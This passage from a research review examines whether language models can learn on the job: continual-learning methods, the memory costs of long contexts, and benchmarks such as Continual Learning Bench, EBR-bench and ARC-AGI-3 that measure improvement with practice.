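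The researchers rebuilt Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights in this way, which took another 15 billion tokens of training. The rebuilt models were tested on sorting short texts into categories as new categories were added, up to 150 in one test. They did better than elastic weight consolidation and the ordinary models using in-context learning. In another test, models were given two languages to learn in sequence, Manchu and Kalamang, and then translated both into English. In-context learning worked for either language alone but lost most of its ability when the languages came one after the other. Hope with three extra levels of memory almost matched in-context learning's scores on one language at a time.

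A sequence of two languages is short, and *Nested Learning* acknowledges that forgetting is not "solved". It attributes forgetting to limited capacity, which forces a network to discard old information to make room for new. This is consistent with the trouble the overtrained small models had with Spanish.

### Giving the model better lessons

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to imitate text that it would not have written itself, and this can move the weights further than the lesson requires. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, therefore let the model turn an expert's example into a lesson in its own style. For each question, the method takes three steps:

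1. The model answers the question without help.
2. A copy of the model, which also has an expert's answer in its context window, gives its own probabilities for each token of the first answer.
3. Training moves the unaided model's probabilities towards those of the copy.

After training, the model should answer without the example roughly as it would have answered with it. In a test of using software tools, Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba with 7 billion weights, solved 42% of the problems unaided and all of them when shown the expert's answer. The copy that was shown the expert's answer also stayed closer to the model's usual behaviour than a model fine-tuned on the expert's answers in the ordinary way, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26.

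The model then learned three skills in sequence: answering science questions, using tools and reasoning about medical problems. It kept each skill while it learned the next. With ordinary fine-tuning, performance on each skill dropped as soon as training on another began.

The method also worked for facts. Shenfeld and colleagues tested it with Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, after the model's training data ended. After self-distillation, the model got every detail right on 89% of questions, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers and 9% after training on the articles. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, self-distillation scored 98% and ordinary fine-tuning 80%. A model with the correct article in its context window got 91% on the direct questions, so self-distillation had put almost as much into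 the weights as the model could get from reading.

Larger models benefited more from self-distillation. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it did worse in a model with 3 billion weights, four points better with 7 billion and seven points better with 14 billion, the largest size tested. This makes sense because the copy can teach only what it learns from the example in its context window. The method needs about 2.5 times as much computing as ordinary fine-tuning, and models still forget some of what they knew. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) warns that related methods can fail in models that reason at length, although those methods aim to improve performance on mathematics problems with checkable answers rather than to add new knowledge.

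Self-distillation still needs experts to provide the examples. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which the model writes its own training material. The model reads a passage and lists statements that follow from it. The system fine-tunes an adapter on this list, then tests the updated model on questions about the passage without showing it the passage. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to write more lists like the ones that helped most.

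Qwen2.5-7B answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any training and 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Training on lists it wrote itself raised its score to 39.7%, and two rounds of reinforcement learning raised it to 47.0%, slightly higher than with lists written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. The form of the material therefore mattered far more than repeated exposure to the passage. When the model trained on 200 passages together, it scored 43.8%. When it trained on passages one at a time, its answers about earlier ones gradually got worse. Zweiger and colleagues did nothing specific to prevent this, but suggest that training could also penalise forgetting. People still had to supply the questions for each passage, and testing a single list took 30 to 45 seconds.

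In a second experiment, a model with 1 billion weights chose how to train itself on visual puzzles that came with only a few examples. It picked ways to vary the examples, such as rotating them, and training settings such as the step size. After reinforcement learning, 72.5% of its choices led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before. But Zweiger and colleagues had selected puzzles that the model could solve with the right training. They also tested each choice separately, so the experiment does not show whether the gains could build up.

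### Learning from use

In all of these experiments, researchers chose the material in advance. A model that learned on the job would have to use whatever happened there, and it would usually get only one attempt at each task.

In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) built a system that learns this way behind an ordinary chat service. An automatic checker scores each conversation, and the system stores it. The system then trains a LoRA adapter on a mixture of recent conversations and loads the new adapter while the service keeps running. They tested it with Qwen3-8B, which had to follow a complicated set of rules while another AI tried to talk it into breaking them. The attacker changed its approach as the model improved.

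A model trained with a form of self-distillation followed the rules 75.2% of the time after 100 scenarios, in five blocks of 20. Two more conventional reinforcement learning algorithms ended at 49.0% and 43.9%. The model followed the rules 27.2% of the time without training, and 24.1% with in-context learning, using examples from earlier scenarios in its context window. With self-distillation, scores on earlier blocks ended an average of 4.2 points below their best, compared with 8.9 points for in-context learning.

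Reusing old conversations made learning faster. With one of the conventional algorithms, performance improved as the system reused each conversation for up to 25 updates, but training became unstable at 50. By then, the model behaved quite differently from the version that had produced the stored conversations. Training with self-distillation remained stable at 50 updates.

Few jobs come with an automatic checker. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested what happens when a model has to rely on its own opinion or the user's reaction instead. Small models, with 0.6 or 1.7 billion weights, attempted 30 tasks a day. Every night, an adapter was trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted, mixed with other recent lessons. The study included 127 runs, some lasting a simulated year. In the main task, shopping in a simulated online store, the smaller model started with a score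 of about 13 out of 100.

| What decided which attempts to learn from | Score on day 14 | Last score |
|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | 64 | 61 (day 365, one run) |
| The model itself, after hearing the user's reaction | 15 | 5 (day 365, average of five runs) |
| A separate model that looked for clear verdicts from the user | 45 | 15 (day 60, average of five runs) |

The model that judged its own work improved for about six days and then lost all its gains. In the two-week runs, 17% to 47% of the examples that self-judging models learned from were failed attempts they had accepted. Kongsilp also tried four kinds of adapter, including some that froze earlier learning, but the decline continued with all of them.

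User reactions caused a different problem, because people may thank a model even when it fails. Kongsilp trained a separate model to interpret the reactions, and an early version counted thanks as success. In three of the five runs with that version, simulated shoppers gave up and thanked the shopping model for trying. After learning from one to three such cases on the first night, the shopping model almost stopped buying anything and never recovered.

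A later version ignored reactions that didn't clearly say whether the result was right. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14 but had fallen to between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though no more than 10% of their lessons were failures. The models learned from about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for models that were given the true outcome. Having so few lessons may explain the decline, but Kongsilp did not test this, and earlier runs with even fewer lessons had kept their gains for two weeks.

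A model that learns from users' reactions can't learn what the users don't know, even if it reads those reactions perfectly. In a customer service test, the simulated customers couldn't see whether the model had changed their booking, and they often thanked it when it had not. About 80% of the accepted lessons came from failed attempts, and the larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. When lessons were judged by the true outcome instead, here too the rate fell, to 13%. About three quarters of the successes came from airline tasks, so the model mostly practised those. Its success rate in telephone support, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%.

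The year-long success in the online store is less impressive than it looks, because nearly all of the model's improvement came from learning to complete a purchase. At first it usually browsed until it ran out of time. The products it bought matched the requests no better than before. The runs that used the true outcome also differed from the others in some details of training, which may account for part of the gap between them.

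### Scale, duration and supervision

| Method | Largest model | Longest sequence | What people had to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-generated replay | 1 billion | Four simple tasks, with a 2-million-weight model | Training text for each task |
| Sparse memory | 1.3 billion | 1,000 facts | The facts, in many paraphrases |
| Blocks at different speeds | 8 billion | Two languages, or up to 150 categories | Texts and examples |
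| Self-distillation | 14 billion | Three skills, with a 7-billion-weight model | Expert answers |
| Self-written lessons | 7 billion | 200 passages, learned together | Passages and test questions |
| Learning from a live service | 8 billion | 100 scenarios | Rules and an automatic checker |
| Nightly learning | 1.7 billion | One year, with a 0.6-billion-weight model | The true outcome of each task |

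None of these experiments used a frontier model, and it's hard to predict whether the results would be better or worse at that scale. Self-distillation worked better with larger models, and Marek and colleagues found that larger models forgot less than smaller ones with the same pretraining error. But Fallah and colleagues cite a study in which forgetting got worse as models grew. Frontier developers may have unpublished results.

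The sequences are short compared with even a new employee's first six months. The only model that kept learning for a year practised one narrow skill, and the tests that taught several skills taught at most four. Nobody has yet trained a model on a long sequence covering a wide range of work and checked that it kept its general abilities and its safety training.

Lack of supervision seems a more serious obstacle than forgetting. Several methods now keep forgetting low, at least for a while, when somebody provides sound lessons. Without such lessons, Kongsilp's models learned from their own mistakes as if they were successes, and protecting old knowledge can't correct that. An employee faces the same polite customers and missing information, but can ask a colleague, notice a returned order or work out later that something went wrong. No published system has yet shown that it can keep learning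 in its weights by the test set out at the start, which is steady improvement over weeks of ordinary use with the feedback an employee gets. Central retraining gives developers time to filter the lessons before they reach the model, which is a good reason to keep doing it even if they solve forgetting.

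## Can a long context and written notes replace learning in the weights?

A model might not need to learn in its weights if it could reread a record of its first six months on the job before every request. Patel made the case for this view in June 2026, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, before arguing against it. The argument is that AI companies are training models on millions of tasks with checkable answers, hoping to produce a model that can learn many kinds of task well within a session. This training is wasteful, but a developer pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. New employees often take six months or more to become worth their pay, and a large enough context window could hold a record of those six months.

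Amodei had made a similar argument to Patel in February. Asked when a model could match a video editor with six months' experience, he described one that would read the history of past edits, look up what viewers wrote about earlier interviews, and ask Patel and his staff questions. He thought longer contexts only require developers to train models on longer texts and find the memory to run them.

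Written notes could let a model keep more information than fits in its context window. *When Memories Get Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that context and written memory together can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. Using context and notes also avoids much of the trouble with giving each user a personal copy of the model. A customer could take a file of notes to a competitor's model, whereas Patel predicts in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026) that learning in the weights will tie customers to one provider.

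### How a model learns from its context

For every token, each attention operation in a transformer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search term, the key like a label that a search can match, and the value holds the information that the search retrieves. The operation compares the current token's query q with the key kᵢ of each earlier token, turns the results into shares that add up to 1, and blends the values vᵢ in those proportions:

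aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d), output = Σ aᵢvᵢ

Here d is the length of the lists. If the scores after division by √d are 4 for one token and 0 for two others, the shares are 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02. The output is then almost a copy of the first token's value.

Two such operations in successive layers can learn a word pair from a single example. If the context reads "chat cat chien dog chat", the earlier operation copies information about each word into the list of numbers for the next word, so the list for "cat" records that "chat" came before it. The later operation, which researchers call an induction head, uses the final "chat" as its search term, finds that record and retrieves "cat". An induction head continues any pattern of the form A B … A with B, even if the words are made up.

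This counts as learning because the context can supply facts that the training data lacked, although the model's procedure for using them stays fixed.

### People and transformers on the same task

People can also work out an answer from what is in front of them or recall it from earlier practice. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) tested what makes a learner rely on one or the other. They trained 530 people, in several experiments, and small transformers on versions of the same task.

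Each participant saw an image surrounded by a ring of seven images and seven digits. One image in the ring matched the one in the centre, and the correct answer was the digit three steps clockwise from it. Nobody explained the rule, but participants saw the correct answer after every attempt. They could either work out the rule or memorise which digit went with which image.

The researchers varied how often the images repeated. At one extreme, each of the 150 training trials had a different image in the centre, and at the other, a single image appeared 139 times. They then tested everyone without feedback. Answering correctly required the rule for new images and memory for familiar images with no match in the ring. Guessing would score 10%.

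| Training images | Test | People | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All different | New images (rule) | 86% | Nearly 100% |
| All different | Familiar images (memory) | 7% | About 10% |
| Mostly one image | New images (rule) | 17% | About 10% |
| Mostly one image | Familiar images (memory) | 97% | Nearly 100% |

People and transformers switched from the rule to memory at about the same level of repetition, and very few learned both. But when half the training trials used varied images and half used repetitive ones, in random order, 17 of 50 people and about 31 of 50 transformers learned both.

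The participants and the transformers also seemed to apply the rule in similar ways. In one experiment, participants moved a small clear patch over a blurred screen, which showed where they were looking. Those who had learned the rule usually found the matching image and then moved to its digit. The transformers did the same two operations with two attention layers, except that they linked every image in the ring to its digit simultaneously.

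The order of training affected people and transformers differently. People who saw the varied images first and the repetitive ones later kept the rule and also memorised the repeated images. Those trained in the reverse order did worse with the rule. The transformers lost whatever they had learned first, in either order. The evidence for the human effect is moderate, because it comes from two groups of 50, and groups that alternated between the two kinds of training did not differ significantly from either.

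These transformers had only two layers and trained on 640,000 examples, compared with at most 150 for each person. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield warn against concluding that brains and transformers use the same algorithm. The transformers' ability to use their context was stored in their weights, which matters more for the larger dispute. Repetitive training erased the ability that varied training had produced. A developer who keeps updating a model on one company's routine work might weaken its in-context learning in the same way, though such small networks are weak evidence about a frontier model.

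### What six months of context would cost

While a model works, the software stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Engineers call this store the KV cache. As an illustration, take a model with 80 layers, each with 8 sets of keys and values that are 128 numbers long, at two bytes per number. These are the dimensions of the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3. Each token then needs

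2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB

where the first 2 counts the key and the value. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours. At 10,000 tokens an hour, roughly what a person would say in an hour of non-stop talking, that makes 10 million tokens and a cache of 3.3 TB.

The model's weights take up about 140 GB, so the cache would outgrow them after about 430,000 tokens and end up 23 times their size. Holding the cache for one user would take 18 chips with 192 GB of memory each, and the hardware would have to read the whole cache to produce each new token. An editor's job would need far more memory, because video fills a context window much faster than text.

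In *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era*, O'Neill and Partridge (2026) conclude from this growth that no amount of engineering will remove the limit. They work for Baseten, a company that hosts AI models. Their conclusion holds for a cache that keeps everything, but developers can make it keep less in several ways.

With sliding-window attention, a layer uses only a fixed number of recent tokens. The computation per token stops growing, but the layer loses access to tokens outside the window, as TechTalks' *How test-time training allows models to ‘learn’ long documents* (2026) explains. Designers can combine sliding-window layers with layers that keep every token. If 60 of the 80 layers kept only the last 4,000 tokens and the other 20 kept everything, the cache would shrink to 0.8 TB, but only those 20 layers could access older tokens directly.

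Linear attention goes further and adds every token to a table S of fixed size. In its simplest form, it stores a token with S ← S + vkᵀ, and a later query retrieves

Sq = Σ vᵢ(kᵢ·q)

The table never grows, but any earlier token whose key overlaps with the query contributes to the result, whether or not it is relevant. The same kind of overlap caused forgetting in the two-weight model. If each key has 128 numbers, at most 128 keys can have no overlap with one another, so a job of 10 million tokens would produce a lot of interference.

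Another way is to train a small cache in advance. In *Cartridges* (2025), Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues did this for collections of documents. Their caches used about 39 times less memory than ordinary ones, and the system produced text 26 times faster without losing quality. The same memory reduction would shrink the 3.3 TB to about 84 GB. But the method suits documents that many people consult and that rarely change. A job adds material every day, and each addition would require more training. Training a cache every night is also close to training an adapter every night, so it is a doubtful example of avoiding weight updates.

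Compaction saves the most memory inside the window, but its losses can build up. A job of ten million tokens would fill a million-token window ten times. If each summary kept 90% of the important details in the previous one, only about 35% of those from the start of the job would remain after ten summaries. The model also has to decide which details are important before it is clear what later work will require.

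Retrieval avoids that decision by keeping the full record outside the model and fetching passages when they seem relevant. Ten million tokens of plain text take up only about 40 MB. Finding the right passage is difficult, and sometimes there isn't one. An editor may learn from 200 episodes that the audience prefers stories to advice, even though nobody wrote this down. Retrieval can supply that lesson only if the model has already inferred it and recorded it.

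### What context may fail to provide

Patel's reply to the optimists starts from Amodei's remark that models can get worse when they run with longer contexts than they trained on. Patel asks how practice at office work would prepare a model to build a business if training on short tasks doesn't prepare it for long ones. He concedes that he may be reading too much into the remark. Amodei was talking about text length, and the remedy he had in mind was to train on longer texts.

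He also objects that almost nothing that happens in users' sessions improves the model, although by his estimate running models for users takes 30% to 50% of an AI company's computing. This is a good reason for developers to want learning in the weights, but an employer whose assistant remembers its six months on the job has less reason to care what it could have learned elsewhere.

Patel's most important objection is about skill. People compress what they experience, which he thinks helps them generalise, whereas a context window is like the memory of someone who can recite tables of random numbers. In August he used his saxophone comparison again to argue that notes can't pass on many of the skills a job requires. That is surely true of playing the saxophone, which takes practised fingers and breath, but it is a conjecture for work such as editing or accounting.

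In the comments on his 2026 post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives a more technical reason to expect a limit. He imagines a model whose training data contains no linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) and nothing derived from it. Someone then puts several linear algebra textbooks into its context window. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books.

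Byrnes's argument starts from the fact that each layer of a transformer can use only the results of the layers below it. A result from a high layer can reach the lower layers only if the model writes it down as a token, which it then reads with the same weights as before. In linear algebra, concepts build on one another, so nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrix multiplication. Byrnes thinks this chain of concepts has more steps than a model can complete in one pass through its layers. If so, the model's own notes won't help, because it can't understand them any better than it could understand a textbook on the subject.

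Another participant in the discussion replied that good notes could shorten the chain. A model might write an explanation suited to its own early layers, so that later passes could use the idea at once. The cached keys and values would then serve the same purpose as updated weights, and reinforcement learning could train the model to write such explanations. He conceded that current models are bad at this and that the training might be very inefficient.

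The constraint on the layers is well established for ordinary transformers, but nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes proposed it. The earlier translation test with Manchu and Kalamang shows that models can learn something substantial from their context. It doesn't settle whether context can replace learning in the weights, because a new language still has nouns, verbs and word order, which the models had already learned. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that in-context learning mostly recombines concepts the model already has. That would be enough for many jobs. A new accountant, for example, has to learn the firm's habits and how to deal with its difficult clients, but seldom has to learn a new branch of mathematics.

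There is better evidence that context can fail to change habits. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield tested people and transformers on trials where a familiar image appeared in the ring, but the rule pointed to a different digit from the one in training. Those trained mostly on repeated images tended to ignore the ring and give the old answer, while those trained on varied images followed the ring. Fallah and colleagues also tested a model that got better at following its rules after training on earlier conversations, but not when it had examples from them in its context window. Developers train commercial assistants extensively to follow instructions, so this weakness may be smaller in frontier models.

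Another risk is that the notes are wrong. Suppose a model writes a note after one complaint that the audience dislikes long clips. In later sessions it follows the note and picks short clips, so it gets no evidence of how a long one would have done. If it reviews the note, it does so with the same weights that produced the mistake. This can clearly happen, but the claim that models can't learn to check and correct their notes is a conjecture. Learning in the weights doesn't prevent such mistakes either, as Kongsilp showed with models trained on their own failed attempts. Mistakes in notes are at least easier to fix, because a person can read the notes and delete the wrong sentence.

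## Do current systems get better with practice?

Most benchmarks can't show whether a model improves with practice, because they give it separate tasks and clear its context window between them. Suppose one model gets 70% of a company's accounting tasks right in its first week and still gets 70% right in its tenth, while another goes from 30% to 60%. Only the second has learned on the job, but an ordinary benchmark would rank the first higher because it is more capable throughout.

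Repeating the benchmark wouldn't help much either. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) points out that designers choose benchmark tasks to be varied and independent, so solving one teaches little that is useful for the next. A strong model can also do well on a long series of tasks without learning anything from them. Tests of AI memory usually check whether a system can recall something from an earlier conversation, which doesn't show that remembering it improves the system's work.

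### Comparing experience with a fresh start

Continual Learning Bench contains six series of related tasks. Each series has a hidden structure that a system can discover and use in later tasks. Two or three specialists reviewed each series to check that it was realistic and that experience should help. The similarly named CL-bench is a different benchmark that tests learning from material in the context window.

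| Series | Number of tasks | What a system can learn | What earns a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | 120 hands | The fixed habits of each opponent | Profit |
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones | An accurate map of the frequencies in use |
| Database questions | 40 | How the database is organised | Correct answers with few queries |
| Disease studies | 20 | How patients' traits affect survival | Better estimates than a simple average |
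| Software bugs | 19 | The layout and conventions of two codebases | Working fixes in few steps |
| Furniture sales | 12 | Growth rates by product and city | Accurate forecasts |

In the database series, a system answers 40 questions about Amazon product reviews. It isn't given the database's layout, which the designers made hard to guess by abbreviating column names and storing electronics prices in cents but other prices in dollars. The system can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer after q queries earns 1 − q/15, and a wrong answer earns nothing.

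In question 8, the system must count the verified electronics purchases. If it remembers the right table and column from earlier questions, it can answer with one query for a reward of 0.93. If it has to look for them again, it might need three queries, which would reduce the reward to 0.80.

After question 20, the designers change the database. They add a column of updated electronics prices but leave the old column in place. They also split the dates of musical instrument reviews into years and months, and delete 30% of the original dates. Some of the old queries still run but now give wrong answers, so the system has to detect that part of what it learned is out of date.

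To separate learning from capability, Asawa and colleagues run each system on the same tasks twice, once with its accumulated experience and once from a fresh start each time. The gain on task t is

gₜ = rₜ(with experience) − rₜ(fresh start)

where r is the reward. A hard question lowers both rewards, so the subtraction removes most of the effect of difficulty. To compare different series, they divide the average gain by the largest gain the system could have made:

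normalised gain = (R_experience − R_fresh) / (R_max − R_fresh)

Here each R is an average reward, and R_max is the highest possible average. For example, Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, earned a total of 22.1 out of 40 on the database questions with experience and 8.2 without it. It gained 13.9 out of a possible 31.8, or 43.6%.

Asawa and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and memory method. The simplest method was in-context learning, which keeps the whole history in the context window. In the notepad method, the model keeps its own notes. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ones that seem relevant, while ACE keeps a "playbook" that it updates after every task. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex compact the conversation when it gets long. The table gives the normalised gain, averaged over the six series, for the two models they tested most widely.

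| Memory method | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain in-context learning | 25.4% | 20.1% |
| Claude Code or Codex | 23.9% | 14.6% |
| Notepad | 18.2% | 7.8% |
| Mem0 | not tested | 20.2% |
| ACE | not tested | 8.6% |

These figures come from the paper. The online leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, covers the same 12 combinations but gives slightly different results. With Sonnet, plain in-context learning and Claude Code both score 24.1%. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 scores 22.4% and plain in-context learning scores 18.9%.

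Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning outperforms dedicated memory systems, but a safer conclusion is that the dedicated systems have yet to show an advantage. The notepad and ACE did do worse, and ACE cost more than three times as much to run as plain in-context learning with the same model. But Mem0 did about as well as plain in-context learning in the paper and better on the leaderboard. The margins of error are also wide, at 3.6 points either way for Sonnet's 25.4% and 5.7 for Claude Code's 23.9%. They probably understate the uncertainty, because they reflect repeated runs with experience, whereas the researchers ran each fresh-start comparison only once. Dedicated systems may be more useful in longer jobs, where the full history would no longer fit in the context window.

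More capable models did not always learn more. With plain in-context learning, Claude Opus 4.7 had a normalised gain of 19.5%, compared with 25.4% for the smaller Sonnet. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.2%, compared with 16.4% for Google's cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. A company that uses ordinary test scores to choose a model for a long job could therefore pick one that learns less on the job.

The gain of 25.4% is closer to the best possible score than it looks, because even a perfect learner could not reach 100%. That would mean answering every database question without a single query and fixing every software bug in one step. The results show that experience helps these models. Nobody has published human scores for these tasks, though Snorkel AI says it is working on some, so we can't yet say how the models' learning compares with a person's.

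### When experience misleads

Experience sometimes made performance worse. Over 120 hands of poker, Sonnet with a notepad won about 1,150 chips when it kept its notes and about 3,170 when it started every hand from scratch. Asawa and colleagues report that systems often keep relying on wrong early conclusions even after feedback shows their answers are wrong.

Current systems can also overreact to feedback. In the furniture series, one system treated its earlier forecasts of king-size bed sales in New York as too high, so it forecast about 230 a year from 2035 to 2039. After the next score, it treated its forecasts as too low and predicted sales of 321 in 2036, rising to 580 in 2040, which gave one round of feedback more weight than years of earlier evidence.

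Another system failed to use what it had already seen. The disease series asks for survival estimates for 36 groups of patients, but each study measures only some of the relevant traits. By the 15th study, the system had seen data on many of the traits that study did not measure. It still treated 28 groups as irrelevant to the study and gave them all the same estimate. Its reward was 0.005, compared with an average maximum of 0.162.

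These mistakes are a form of the stability-plasticity problem, although the models' weights never change. Asawa and colleagues measured the two sides of the problem by looking separately at the first task after each change of conditions, when a system can rely only on older experience. GPT-5.4 with plain in-context learning gained almost nothing on those first tasks. Sonnet with a notepad carried over the most, but adapted less well to new information. Plain in-context learning keeps the old evidence available, so its poor results on those first tasks suggest that a larger memory won't be enough unless models also get better at judging what still applies.

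### Ten attempts at a board game

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, built a test with longer tasks and slower feedback. It uses Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness, which is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have learned it in training. The test covers the first five in-game days, which take an experienced person two to four hours to play, and has 21 objectives that players must discover for themselves. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a model normally plays ten times and only the better of its last two scores counts, so it can use the first eight playthroughs to experiment and take notes.

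The first results were poor. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reports that scores stayed roughly flat over up to 30 playthroughs for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models scored higher than those from a year before because they started at a higher level, but they were not noticeably better at learning.

The models kept making the same tactical mistakes. When something in the game tires the player, they lose cards from their deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round this way and gets about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and got fewer than eight rounds. Random play lost 3.5 cards a round.

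The models also experimented too little. Players build a deck of 24 cards before each playthrough, and the best decks may allow twice the score of the worst. Even a rough classification gives 32 types of deck, yet each model used its most common type in at least half of its practice games, and one used the same type every time. Opus 4.8 tried only a fifth to a quarter as many decks as some older models.

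Epoch then gave the models a guide with all the advice one experienced player could think of. This added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, although a more detailed guide that Epoch wrote later helped more. So part of the problem was that the models struggled to carry out good advice, which better notes alone could not have fixed.

In July and August, Epoch recruited 15 people to play under similar conditions for $30 an hour, plus bonuses for high scores. Two dropped out early, and the best of the other 13 reached all 21 objectives. The participants came from the personal and professional networks of the benchmark's creators, and some already knew the game, so they are a useful comparison but don't represent the general public.

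Scores then jumped with GPT-6 Astra. Epoch reports that the latest models now outperform the median person on average and occasionally match the best person. But Astra's jump involved a card that lets a player avoid much of the work of managing tiredness and travelling efficiently. The best human player had used the same card, and earlier models had played it without identifying how powerful it was.

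In September, Epoch banned the card so that the test would not depend on finding "one weird trick". It retested Astra and three other recent models without the card, and the ban made little difference to several models other than Astra. The ban makes the score a better measure of general skill at the game. But if Astra discovered the trick through practice, the ban also removes something we would usually call learning in a person. We can't tell from a high final score whether Astra discovered it that way, because a capable model might have spotted the trick in its first game.

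### The difference that practice makes

Epoch therefore also calculates a learning score. For an AI system, this is the difference between its best results in two separate runs. In one run, the system plays ten times and only the last two playthroughs count. In the other, it plays only twice and has to score as highly as possible straight away.

Researchers can't erase a person's memory between games, so Epoch measures human learning by subtracting the best score in the first two playthroughs from the best score in the last two. Participants knew that their early games didn't count and may have used them to explore. Suppose someone who could have scored 6 at the start scores only 3 because she is trying things out, and later scores 12. Her learning score is 9, although she improved by only 6. Epoch read the records of play and found no one treating the early games as throwaway, but it accepts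 that the human scores may be somewhat inflated. The human scores are not directly comparable with the AI scores.

In July, the AI learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, in one of several experimental settings, Claude Opus 5.5 reached 5 more of the 21 objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other frontier models gained 2 to 3. The title of Epoch's July report is therefore out of date. The gain of 5 is substantial, though it is the best result. Epoch also found that going up to 18 playthroughs had little further effect, and stopped running that many in September.

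Generality Labs, which Epoch hired to audit the benchmark in July, thought the setup might understate the models' ability. It praised the game as "extremely well constructed" but had doubts about its use as a test of continual learning. The models left contradictions in their notes and filled them with anecdotes instead of strategy. The auditors suggested forcing models to reorganise their notes regularly, warning them before compaction and using the same compaction method for every model.

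Epoch declined these suggestions because it wants to know whether models will organise their notes without prompting, and how well they work with the compaction tools ordinary users have. This is reasonable for predicting how a model will do at a job today, but it makes the benchmark a poor guide to the most a model could learn. Scores also depend heavily on the settings. More frequent compaction raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points, or nearly three objectives, and lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9. Either change is about as large as the learning score of most frontier models.

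### Working out the rules of a new game

Models have made much faster progress on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games on a grid of up to 64 by 64 coloured cells. Players have to work out the rules and the goal for themselves by acting and watching what changes, and later levels require them to combine what they have learned. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them completed.

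There is no fresh-start run to subtract in this benchmark. It relies instead on the games being new, so that a player has to learn each one during play. The score for a level depends on how many actions the player needs:

level score = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is roughly the median number among people who completed the level. If people need 10 actions, a model that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. The designers cap the score for unusually quick solutions and give later levels more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so a model that matched people on the first three levels and then got stuck would score 6/15, or 40%.

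Only actions count towards the score, so the model can think for any length of time between them. The score therefore measures how much experience a model needs, but not how much computing it uses. A score of 100% is harder to reach than "human-level" suggests, because people who fail a level don't count towards h. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

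| Date (2026) | Model | Software around the model | Score on private games |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC Prize's own | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | ARC Prize's own | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's own ("Standard") | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider's features ("Provider Adapter") | 99.9% |

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose suddenly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) then reported 30.16% for Opus 5, which was run at its second-highest reasoning setting because there was little time for testing.

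### What the harness lets a model remember

The two Astra scores come from the same model in different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows a model what has happened, passes on its actions and controls how much of its earlier work it can still see. OpenAI had looked into the harness's effect in July, after its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It could see its past moves and short notes, but the harness discarded the oldest ones once the history passed 175,000 characters.

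OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard setup without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

ARC Prize now publishes results from both kinds of harness. In the Standard harness, every model gets the same simple interface and has to decide what to write in its visible notes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses the developer's compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none", far above its best score in the Standard harness.

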